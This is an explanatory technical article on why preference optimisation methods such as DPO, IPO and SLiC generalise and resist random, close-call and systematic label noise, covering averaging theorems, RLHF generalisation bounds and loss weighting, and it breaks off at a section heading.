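# Why preference optimisation methods generalise and resist label noise

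## What preference optimisation does, and what generalisation and label noise mean

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected. Human annotators or another language model supply the labels. Developers usually apply the method late, after the model has learned from a large body of text and has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it imitates given responses. Part of the appeal is that collecting judgements on two answers is often easier than having an expert write a good one. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used the best-known direct method or a variant of it.

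Such models often improve on prompts that were not in the training data, even though many of the training labels are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts that share at 20 to 40%. Both results need explaining, because a network with billions of parameters has room to memorise many labels, including wrong ones.

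### From preference pairs to a trained model

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). To connect scores with labels they normally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

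When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% probability if the gap is 1 and 95% if the gap is 3. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) over the dataset.

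In the second stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards the following goal:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses generated by π. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and its scores become unreliable outside that range.

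Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that both stages collapse into one. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the goal above. For any reward function, the model that maximises it has the form

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

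r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What is left contains nothing except probabilities that the two language models can supply:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)))

with y_c the chosen and y_r the rejected response. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive when training has made the response more likely and negative when training has made it less likely. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the reward margin, and DPO does nothing except push this margin up, pair by pair.

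In theory, RLHF and DPO lead to the same model, but in practice they depend on generalisation at different points. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF needs the reward model to correctly score responses that no annotator compared. DPO avoids that step, but it relies on changes learned from a fixed set of responses carrying over to whatever the model later writes.

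### One pair worked through

A language model assigns a response a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the logarithm of that probability is a sum, and for a response of any length it is a fairly large negative number. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the log-probabilities for one pair are these:

| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
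|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −39 | −1 | −0.1 |

The reward margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, so the DPO loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554. This is lower than before training, when the two models were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2, or about 0.693.

### The general form and its three usual cases

Other functions can replace the logistic function here. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference learning as binary classification, where the aim is a positive reward margin. The natural loss is 1 for each pair whose margin has the wrong sign and 0 for the rest. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. Training instead minimises the average of f(reward margin), where f is a smoother function. Three choices of f cover the methods most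 often studied. The last two columns use the worked pair.

| Method | f(z), with z the reward margin | Minimum | Loss at z = 0 | Loss at z = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | none; keeps falling | 0.693 | 0.554 |
| IPO (squared) | (z − 1/2)² | at z = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | from z = 1 onwards | 1 | 0.7 |

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimisation) because the logistic loss never reaches a minimum. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry formula can match that certainty only with an infinite gap in reward, and the penalty for leaving the reference model then no longer constrains the trained model. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, one of which always wins. DPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 1 whatever the value of β. IPO's optimum gives it σ(1/(2β)),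 which is 62% for β = 1 and moves back towards an even split as β grows. Real datasets often hold a single label per pair, so a response that 80% of people would prefer can easily look like one that everybody prefers, or like one that nobody prefers if the one person asked belonged to the other 20%.

Tang and colleagues write IPO as (z − 1)², which is the same loss with β doubled and a constant factor in front. The table's version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which theoretical work tends to analyse, differs in more than notation from the method tested in *SLiC-HF*. There, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied the hinge to the model's own log-probabilities, without a reference model, and added a separate term that rewards the model for reproducing a target response.

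### Four things called generalisation

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, use the measure closest to the loss. This is margin accuracy, the share of new pairs from the same source as the training data that have a positive reward margin. Guessing would score 50%. The measure is convenient for proofs because it depends only on whether training moved the two responses apart in the right direction.

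Ranking accuracy is a stricter measure. It is the share of pairs on which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, regardless of the probabilities before training. The worked pair passes the first test because its margin is +0.3, but it fails this one. The trained model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −39, so it is still about 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response. Training reduced this ratio from about 55 in the reference model but did not reverse the ranking.

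Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how far the DPO loss on a pair must fall before the model ranks the pair correctly. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the loss must fall to −log σ(βc). For the worked pair, c is 4 and the threshold is 0.513, so the loss of 0.554 is still too high. With c = 40 the threshold would be 0.018, which training would seldom reach on a typical pair. This helps to explain their finding that released models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. Length also explains some of the low accuracy, because chosen responses tend to be longer and each extra token lowers the total probability. On one validation set, four models scored 40 to 42% on raw probabilities and 53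 to 54% after a correction for length. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and people may still like using a model that scores low on it.

Users notice the text a model writes, and the usual measure of that text is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's responses to those of a stated comparison model. Gao and colleagues compute it on held-out prompts against the SFT model that training began from. A win rate means little unless the reader knows the judge and the comparison model. Zhao and colleagues report that their summarisation model beat human-written reference summaries about 86% of the time, but the judge was the same ranking model that had picked the training pairs, and the model's summaries ran to 38 words, against 27 for the references. Human raters preferred a model trained this way to an earlier RLHF system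 66% of the time. The choice of prompts also matters. Chen and colleagues measured win rate on prompts from the training set, which tests the model's new responses but not how well it handles new prompts.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions. In a DPO run on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, Chen and colleagues saw both rise at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Evidence that a method "generalises" to held-out pairs is therefore only weak evidence that the model writes well, at least once training has gone on for a while.

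The last sense concerns distribution shift, a difference between the prompts or responses used in training and those used in testing. Held-out pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, so even perfect margin accuracy on them doesn't show how a model trained on chat will handle questions about code. Responses can also shift while the prompts stay the same, because the responses the model generates may differ from the stored ones it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training distribution.

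### Three kinds of label noise

Calling a label wrong presupposes a right answer. Gao and colleagues supply one by assumption: a "gold" reward model gives each response its true score, and a label is noise when it points against those scores. That is clean enough for experiments, though it hides a difficulty. If 80% of people prefer one response, an annotator who picks the other may be perfectly sincere, and whether the label counts as an error depends on whether the aim is to learn the majority's view or the spread of views. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the two apart by splitting annotation into two steps. The annotator first forms a preference, which favours a given response with probability p. Something then reverses the label with probability ε, perhaps a lapse of attention or deliberate tampering. The recorded label favours that response with probability

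(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Noise is random when ε is the same for every pair, which makes ε the flip rate of the dataset. The expression can be rearranged as 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2). Random flips move every preference towards an even split but don't reverse it as long as ε is below one half. For example, if p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the recorded preference is 0.68. Because the direction is still correct, more data can compensate for the weaker signal.

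Many real labelling errors occur on pairs where the two responses are almost equally good. In Im and Li's model, the label agrees with the true rewards with probability σ(gap/ω), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards and a larger ω means a less certain annotator. At ω = 1, a pair with a gap of 2 gets the wrong label 12% of the time and a pair with a gap of 0.2 gets it 45% of the time. Gao and colleagues get a similar pattern by modelling a judge that misreads each response's score by a random amount and so mostly confuses responses whose scores are close. Their version suits labels that come from an imperfect reward model. Errors of this kind depend on content, but on any given pair the better response is still more likely to be labelled as preferred.

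Systematic noise pushes labels in a consistent direction. An annotator who favours longer answers makes the same mistake on every pair where the longer answer is worse. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) describe such data as a mixture in which a share 1 − ε of the labels follows the true preference and the rest follow the bias. (Their full version allows several biases at once.) Suppose that 70% of careful annotators would prefer a short, correct answer to a longer one, but 30% of all labels come from a habit of always picking the longer answer. The short answer then wins 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so most labels favour the longer one. Random flips at the same 30% rate would have left the short answer winning 58% of the time. Length is the standard example of such a bias, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds style and formatting.

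Collecting more labels helps with the first two kinds and does little for the third. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider annotators who work under sustained stress. The effects fade as labels accumulate if each person's state pushes their judgements in a different direction. But if the working conditions push everyone the same way, averaging does not remove the shift, and the reward model learns it. They propose this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and do not measure the size of the effect, but the statistical argument holds for any shared bias. Real datasets probably mix all three kinds in differing amounts. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined five public datasets and flagged between 1% and 48% of labels as suspect, depending on the dataset.

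### Candidate explanations

Six explanations are worth testing against the evidence, and several of them could be true together.

- Averaging over similar examples: a wrong label on one prompt competes with correct labels on many prompts like it, and the model learns what most of them have in common. Im and Li prove a version of this for random flips and for close pairs.
- Properties of the loss: the shape of f may limit the pull of a label that conflicts with the rest of the data. Tang and colleagues found similar results across several choices of f once they had tuned β, which is an early reason for doubt.
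- Short training near the reference model: developers stop after a limited number of steps, possibly before the model has had time to memorise individual errors.
- A low-dimensional change in the network: fine-tuning may shift only a few broad features of the model's behaviour, too few to store thousands of separate mistakes.
- The contrast within pairs: what teaches the model may be the difference between the two responses, more than the quality of either. Lambert notes that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family.
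- Abilities already in the starting model: training may bring out what the model could do anyway, in which case even poor labels might be enough. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the initial model and the data.

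## Theory: wrong labels average out across similar examples

Randomly flipping preference labels at a rate ε below one half doesn't change which response the majority prefers, but it can make the preference look much weaker. If 90% of careful annotators would choose the first of two responses and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, 66% of the recorded labels will favour the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. A reward model fitted to unlimited data of this kind would rank the two responses correctly but put their rewards too close together.

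Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only preserve the order of the true rewards, since any increasing transformation of them picks out the same best response. That holds when the reward model chooses among finished candidates. In RLHF the rewards also have to outweigh the KL penalty, so when random label flips compress the rewards, the trained model stays closer to the reference model even if every ranking is correct.

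With a finite dataset, the majority can also be wrong by chance. Among N pairs that bear on the same point, such as whether a polite refusal is better than a rude one, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by N(1 − 2ε) on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(Nε(1 − ε)). At a flip rate of ε = 0.4 and N = 2,000, the average lead is 400 and the standard deviation is 44, so a wrong majority is practically impossible. With 200 pairs, the lead is 40 and the standard deviation is 14, and a wrong majority would occur once or twice in a thousand datasets. A lead of three standard deviations requires about 16 pairs at a flip rate of 20%, 216 at 40%, 890 at 45% and 22,500 at 49%. As ε approaches one half, the number of pairs needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

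The calculation assumes that all N labels are for the same question, but preference datasets rarely contain the same question twice. Sun and colleagues contrast them with the public "arenas" that rank chatbots by votes. There, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared with one other response, once. Correct labels therefore have to outnumber wrong ones across different prompts, which works only if the network treats those prompts as similar.

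Two prompts are alike for a network if they have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward network reading embeddings recovers the true preference probabilities as the data grow, provided that the true reward varies smoothly. But the guarantee is very weak in high dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures smoothness and d is the length of the embedding. With s = 4 and d = 4,096, the length in Llama-3.1-8B, a million times more data would reduce this factor by about 1%. Smoothness alone can't explain why a few thousand noisy pairs are often enough, so the embeddings must have some simpler structure.

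### How one pair moves the margin of another

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) shows how training on one pair affects another. A later version appeared as *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025). The test case is a set of statements from the AI company Anthropic, sorted by persona. Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not. The prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement, and the two responses are Yes and No. For the risk-averse persona, the chosen response is Yes for a statement about playing safe and No for one about enjoying large gambles.

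In their model of the network, the prompt x becomes an embedding g(x), and a matrix W turns the embedding into a score for each possible next token. Training changes W from its starting value W₀. When the response is a single token, the reward margin simplifies to

margin = β (y_c − y_r) · (W − W₀) g(x)

where y_c and y_r are vectors that pick out the chosen and the rejected token. The margin is linear in the change to W, which makes the effect of each training pair easy to follow. For a new prompt x̃ with margin r̃, DPO training gives

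speed of r̃ ∝ (1/N) Σᵢ β² · σ(−rᵢ) · mᵢ · (g(x̃) · g(xᵢ))

Each training pair contributes a product of three factors to the sum. The factor σ(−rᵢ) is large when training has not yet fitted pair i and small once it has. The factor mᵢ compares the labels. It is +2 if the new pair and pair i prefer the same token out of the same two, −2 if they prefer opposite ones, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. The last factor is the similarity of the two embeddings.

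Suppose ten training statements fit the persona, and each has an embedding similarity of 0.9 to a new statement that also fits it. Seven have the correct label Yes, and three have been flipped to No. At the start of training every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight of one half. Leaving out this shared weight, the seven correct labels contribute 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 and the three wrong ones contribute −2.7. The total is 3.6, the same as four correctly labelled statements would produce, and no pair had to be labelled twice to get it.

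Statements of the opposite kind matter too. Their correct label is No, so they push the new statement's margin down to the extent that their embeddings resemble it. With equal numbers of both kinds, the initial speed of the new margin is, on average,

(β²/2) · (1 − 2ε) · (similarity to statements of the same kind − similarity to statements of the opposite kind)

The effects of the flip rate and the embedding geometry multiply. If the model represents the two kinds of statement almost identically, the useful signal is small even with perfect labels, and a moderate flip rate can make it smaller than chance fluctuations.

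Similar reasoning holds for the other common losses. Im and Li replace σ(−rᵢ) with −f′(rᵢ), the negative slope of the method's loss function f. For each of these losses, this value is the same for every pair when the margin is zero.

### The guarantee under random flips

To turn this into a theorem about noisy labels, Im and Li add two assumptions. The first is that training stops early. Classical theory often studies networks that have driven the training loss almost to zero, whereas here the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. In the earlier, noise-free analysis the reward margin could grow to at most log 3, or about 1.1, which takes the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.288. (This also limits what training can reverse. If the reference model is more than 3^(1/β) times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, it will still favour the rejected one afterwards.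 At β = 0.1 that ratio is about 59,000, but at β = 1 it is only 3.)

Stopping early matters because the boundary between positive and negative margins in embedding space is initially set by averages and turns slowly at first. The first step of training places it according to the mean embedding of the statements labelled Yes minus the mean embedding of those labelled No. Random flips mix the two groups, which shrinks this difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε but on average leaves its direction unchanged. Im and Li show that for a limited time, which is shorter for higher learning rates and more sharply curved losses, the boundary can turn only slightly from this initial position. During that time the network works much like a classifier that assigns each new statement to the nearer of two means, and the boundary cannot bend around individual wrong labels.

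Im and Li's second assumption is that all embeddings have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and that each of the two kinds of statement follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere. Its density at a point x is proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where μ is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the points cluster around it. They use the rescaled value γ = 2κ/d and write 2φ for the angle between the two central directions.

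They checked part of this on Llama-3.1-8B. The embeddings had an average length of 139.6, with a standard deviation below 1% of that, and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their group's mean. In the von Mises-Fisher model, this similarity corresponds to a γ of about 22, which means the groups are very tightly clustered.

Given these assumptions, the theorem bounds the population risk, which is one minus margin accuracy. With high probability over the draw of the dataset,

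risk ≤ c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, as long as the flip rate satisfies

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

The flip rate does not appear in the first formula, so noise below the threshold does not affect the guarantee. The remaining risk is that a new statement lies so far from its own group that even a well-placed boundary misclassifies it. This risk depends heavily on γ. With d = 512, the exponent is −34 for γ = 1, which makes the bound negligibly small, but about −0.75 for γ = 1/8, which makes the bound almost useless.

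The threshold is a geometric version of the coin-counting argument. Its distance from one half shrinks as √(log N / N), so going from 200 pairs to 2,000 cuts that distance by a little over 60%. When the clusters are loose, N must be at least of order 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. Raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% therefore requires about four times as many pairs, and so does halving γ.

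A separate result describes what happens as the flip rate ε approaches 1/2, and it needs none of the conditions on N, γ or φ. Every pattern of flips has a mirror pattern that flips exactly the other labels, and training on the mirror dataset produces a model with opposite predictions. The average risks at ε and 1 − ε therefore add up to 1, so the risk at ε = 1/2 is 1/2 and the curve has zero curvature there. Accuracy should thus fall along a nearly straight line as ε nears 1/2. If the data are well separated, accuracy stays high for longer and the final drop is steeper.

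Im and Li extend the theorem to annotators who are unsure about close cases, using an equivalent flip rate and a correction of order 1/d. This kind of noise is somewhat less harmful because the wrong labels are concentrated near the boundary, closer on average than the correctly labelled statements.

### Simulations and Llama experiments

The first check uses artificial 512-dimensional data drawn from the distributions in the theorem. Im and Li varied γ from 1/8 to 2 and set the number of training points, N, to 200, 600 or 2,000. They trained a linear model for 10 epochs with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. Accuracy on 2,000 new points declined slowly at first when γ or N was large, and sooner when either was small. Near 50%, all the curves became roughly straight. These results confirm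 the qualitative predictions on data built to fit them, but they don't show whether language models behave the same way.

For that, they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two personas. One was a "desire to remove safety precautions", whose two kinds of statement have similar embeddings. The other was a "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains between parties who cannot affect each other), whose embeddings lie further apart. They trained on 90% of the statements for two epochs at β = 0.1, tested on the remaining 10%, and averaged 10 runs at each flip rate. The acausal-trade model's accuracy held up to a higher flip rate and then fell more steeply, while the safety-precautions model's accuracy began to fall almost linearly at a much lower flip rate. The pattern held for all three losses, and when the errors came from simulated uncertainty about close cases.

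Those uncertainty runs also roughly show how different the two personas are. Im and Li fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings, treated its scores as the true rewards, and searched for the annotator uncertainty ω that would produce a given share of wrong labels. To get 25% wrong, ω had to be 4.8 for safety precautions and 26 for acausal trades.

They then repeated the random-flip experiment with two related models. They measured separation as the distance between the mean embeddings of the two kinds of statement before training.

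| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

For both personas, the instruction-tuned model was the most robust to flipped labels and the 3-billion-parameter model the least, matching the order of their separations. Above a certain separation, further increases made little difference.

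The match is encouraging, but it rests on two personas and three models from one family. The 3-billion-parameter model separates the statements less but is also smaller, and the instruction-tuned model has already learned to answer questions, so separation may be a proxy for general ability. The measure is also a raw distance, not adjusted for how widely the statements of each kind scatter. Still, the result connects two of the candidate explanations. Averaging can use only the similarities that the starting model supplies, so a better starting model could tolerate more label noise.

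Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and choosing a noise-aware method if it is low. If the only labels available are noisy, however, a flip rate of ε shrinks the measured distance between the two means by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so at a flip rate of 30% the measured distance is about 40% of the true one. A low value could therefore mean either that the model separates the two kinds of statement poorly or that the labels are bad.

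### Bounds for RLHF measure something else

In RLHF the language model never sees the labels directly, and the theory has developed separately. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on unseen prompts, the trained model falls short of the best possible model on the RLHF objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) by an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training prompts.

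The proof uses algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt with another and retraining barely changes the objective on any prompt, the model can't have depended much on that one example, and its performance on the training prompts is a fair guide to its performance elsewhere. The proof requires the reward to be a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response. The training prompts must also cover those features almost completely, with an uncovered remainder that shrinks as 1/n. Under these conditions, the bound does not depend on the number of features. Small simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions followed the predicted rate.

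The two theories reach nearly opposite conclusions about long training. For gradient ascent, Li and colleagues get a shortfall of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) after T steps, so more steps help, and matching the 1/√n rate takes about n² of them. The stochastic version, which is closer to practice, takes about n⁴ steps, or a trillion for 1,000 prompts. Im and Li's guarantee, by contrast, no longer holds if training goes on too long. The results differ because Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available, so their model has no wrong labels to memorise. Their theorem therefore helps to explain why RLHF carries over to new prompts, but not why it tolerates bad annotation. They also warn that a stable algorithm will pass on biases in its training data.

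Wrong labels do have a place in the bound of Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They compare the objective measured during training with the true one and split the gap into three parts. One comes from the limited number of prompts and sampled responses. It falls as 1/√n with more prompts, and drawing more responses to the same prompts can't make up for having too few prompts. Another comes from clipping extreme values of the estimated KL penalty. The third is the error of the reward model, which they bound by

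C · √(mean squared error of the reward model on its own training distribution)

The coefficient C is 1 when the language model's prompts and responses follow the distribution on which the reward model was trained, and it rises as the two distributions diverge. If the typical reward error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 3, this part of the bound is 0.3, however many prompts the language model trains on. More preference labels may reduce the reward error if the labelling mistakes are random, because such mistakes average out across similar examples, but optimisation against the reward model can then magnify the remaining error.

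| Result | What it bounds | Main dependence | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li, noise-free | share of new pairs with a wrong-signed margin | falls exponentially with examples per cluster | none |
| Im and Li, noisy | the same share | falls exponentially with dγ²/(2 + γ), below a threshold flip rate | random flips, close cases |
| Li and colleagues | shortfall in reward minus KL penalty on new prompts | 1/√n in prompts | none; true rewards assumed |
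| Tang, Chen and He | gap between measured and true objective | 1/√n in prompts, plus reward error × C, plus clipping error | only through the reward model's error |

None of these quantities is a win rate, the measure used in most experiments with flipped labels.

### How far the averaging argument reaches

Taken literally, the noisy theorem does not cover Im and Li's experiments. In its full form it requires cos φ to be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 1/5, so the two central directions must be at least 157° apart. It also requires tan φ to be at most √(log N). Together these conditions require N to exceed e²⁴, about 26 billion pairs, but the persona runs used about 900.

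The angle between the central directions is also a problem. If the separations in the Llama table are on the same scale as the average embedding length of 139.6, the directions in Llama-3.1-8B are only about 2° apart for safety precautions and 8° apart for acausal trades. Nearly all the embeddings share one large component. It cancels out when Yes and No labels are equally frequent, which may be why the qualitative predictions still hold. The numerical guarantee, however, does not apply, so the theorem is best read as showing which variables matter and in which direction.

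Persona questions also make transfer between examples unusually easy, because every pair contrasts Yes with No and so every label bears directly on every other. Two pairs of essays may share hardly any of the words that decide which response is preferred. Im and Li derived the corresponding equation for longer responses. It still depends on embedding similarity, now at each token position, but also on which tokens occur, how probable they are and how much the model's predictions at different positions overlap. They could not obtain a guarantee from this equation, though it may explain why the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often rise or fall together when the two texts overlap heavily. Averaging would work on open-ended text only if many different pairs pushed the network along shared internal directions, which has to be tested empirically.

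Real datasets also contain many kinds of preference. The noise-free theorem allows for K values, each with its own pair of clusters. Im and Li assume that embeddings have a common component plus a part specific to each value, and that the specific parts are at right angles. Llama-3.1-8B roughly fits this assumption, since the average cosine between different personas was close to zero after they subtracted the common component. The risk bound is 2KQ²e^(−Q/45), with Q examples per cluster. It drops below 1, and so becomes informative, at about 610 examples for one value and 750 for sixteen. The number of examples needed per value grows only with the logarithm of K. In experiments with 1 to 16 personas, margins grew more slowly when there were more personas, and test error increased almost linearly with the number of personas in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

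Because of the right angles, correct labels about one value do little to offset wrong labels about another. The N in the counting argument is therefore the number of pairs of the relevant kind, which may be tiny even in a large dataset. If only 30 pairs concern an unusual type of request and each label has a 40% chance of being flipped, the wrong labels will form a majority about one time in ten. Training can therefore be robust to label noise on average and still produce errors on rare topics, which a general test set would barely detect.

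The argument so far assumes that label flips are independent of content. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when each pair has its own flip probability, with ε as the average, because the proof depends only on how many labels are wrong. But even when the average is low, most labels can be wrong within a group of similar pairs. If annotators mislabel 60% of the pairs in which the better answer is shorter, such pairs make up a tenth of the data, and all other labels are correct, then the overall flip rate is 6%. Yet among N pairs from that tenth, the expected lead of correct labels is N(1 − 1.2) = −0.2N, and collecting more data makes a wrong majority more likely. A network that represents these pairs as a distinct group would learn to prefer the longer answer there.

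Im and Li also consider only a fixed set of pairs and test pairs from the same distribution. Their analysis doesn't cover training in which the model generates new responses and receives feedback on them. Even for fixed data, it covers only early training, and memorisation would be most likely later. All pairs have equal weight at the first step, but the weights then diverge. Under DPO, a mislabelled pair whose margin has fallen to −2 has a weight of 0.88, while a correctly labelled pair at +2 has a weight of 0.12. By then, the numbers of correct and wrong labels alone no longer determine the direction of the next update.

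## Theory: how the loss function weights wrong labels

How the weights of clean and flipped pairs diverge after the first step of training depends on the slope of the loss function.

For DPO, write m for a pair's reward margin according to its recorded label. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin changes only through the trained model π, because the reference model stays frozen. The chain rule then gives

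gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracketed term makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A flipped label swaps the two responses, which reverses the sign of this term. The weight σ(−m), which also appears in Im and Li's equation, scales the update. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weight important because a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

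Once the model has learned the correct preference with a margin of 2, the loss weights a flipped pair by 0.88 and a clean pair by 0.12, so one wrong label has about as much influence on the gradient as seven correct ones.

### The margin at which the pulls balance

Imagine a group of pairs so similar that the model can learn only one margin M for all of them, counted as positive in the correct direction. A share 1 − ε of the labels pull M up with weight σ(−M), and a share ε pull it down with weight σ(M). The net pull is

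(1 − ε)σ(−M) − εσ(M) = σ(−M) − ε

which is zero when

M = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

For a flip rate of ε = 0.2, this margin is 1.39. At that margin, each correct label has a weight of 0.2 and each wrong one a weight of 0.8, so four correct labels offset one wrong one. The balancing margin is 2.20 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.85 at 30% and 0.41 at 40%. It stays positive for any flip rate below one half, so random flips limit the size of the margin but don't reverse its sign.

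The cap may not matter much in practice. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 still allows the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, compared with a factor of only 4 when β = 1. Training may also stop before the margin reaches the cap. The limit of log 3 in Im and Li's noise-free analysis equals the cap at a flip rate of 25%. At lower flip rates the cap is higher, so a run that stayed within that limit would end below the cap.

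This assumes that the pairs share one margin. If the model can fit a single flipped pair without affecting similar pairs, the large weight pushes it to memorise the error. The weight falls only once the model has started to fit the wrong label.

### The same calculation for IPO and SLiC

For any loss f(m), the weight is −f′(m). The last two columns of the table below give the margin to which a group of similar pairs would converge if everyone agreed on the better response.

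| Method | Weight | At m = −2 | At m = 0 | At m = 2 | Settles at, no flips | Settles at, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | never | 1.39 |
| IPO | 1 − 2m | 5 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| SLiC | 1 below m = 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 or more | 1 |

IPO gives a badly misranked pair far more influence than DPO does, and that influence has no upper limit. But IPO also pushes any margin above 1/2 back down, even for a flipped pair, so it never rewards the model for growing ever more certain of a wrong label. A flip rate of ε lowers the margin at which IPO settles from 1/2 to 1/2 − ε.

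SLiC's hinge loss looks ideal on this measure because it gives every label the same weight while the margin is between −1 and 1. The correct labels therefore outweigh the flipped ones at each step, and the margin reaches 1 at any flip rate below one half. The original method loses some of this advantage because it adds an imitation term. In the form that *3D-Properties* (2024) gives, this term keeps raising the probability of the response recorded as chosen even after the hinge has gone flat, so a flipped label keeps training the model to write the worse answer.

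Experiments show that wrong labels do harm the hinge loss, despite its apparent immunity in theory. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit was usually preferred. With no labels flipped, the logistic and hinge losses both reached about 90% accuracy on new pairs. With 40% flipped, accuracy fell to 58.3% for the logistic loss and 57.6% for the hinge. Training ran for a hundred passes over the data, which was probably long enough for the network to fit individual labels, and the assumption of a shared margin fails when that happens.

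### Whether the weighting amplifies noise

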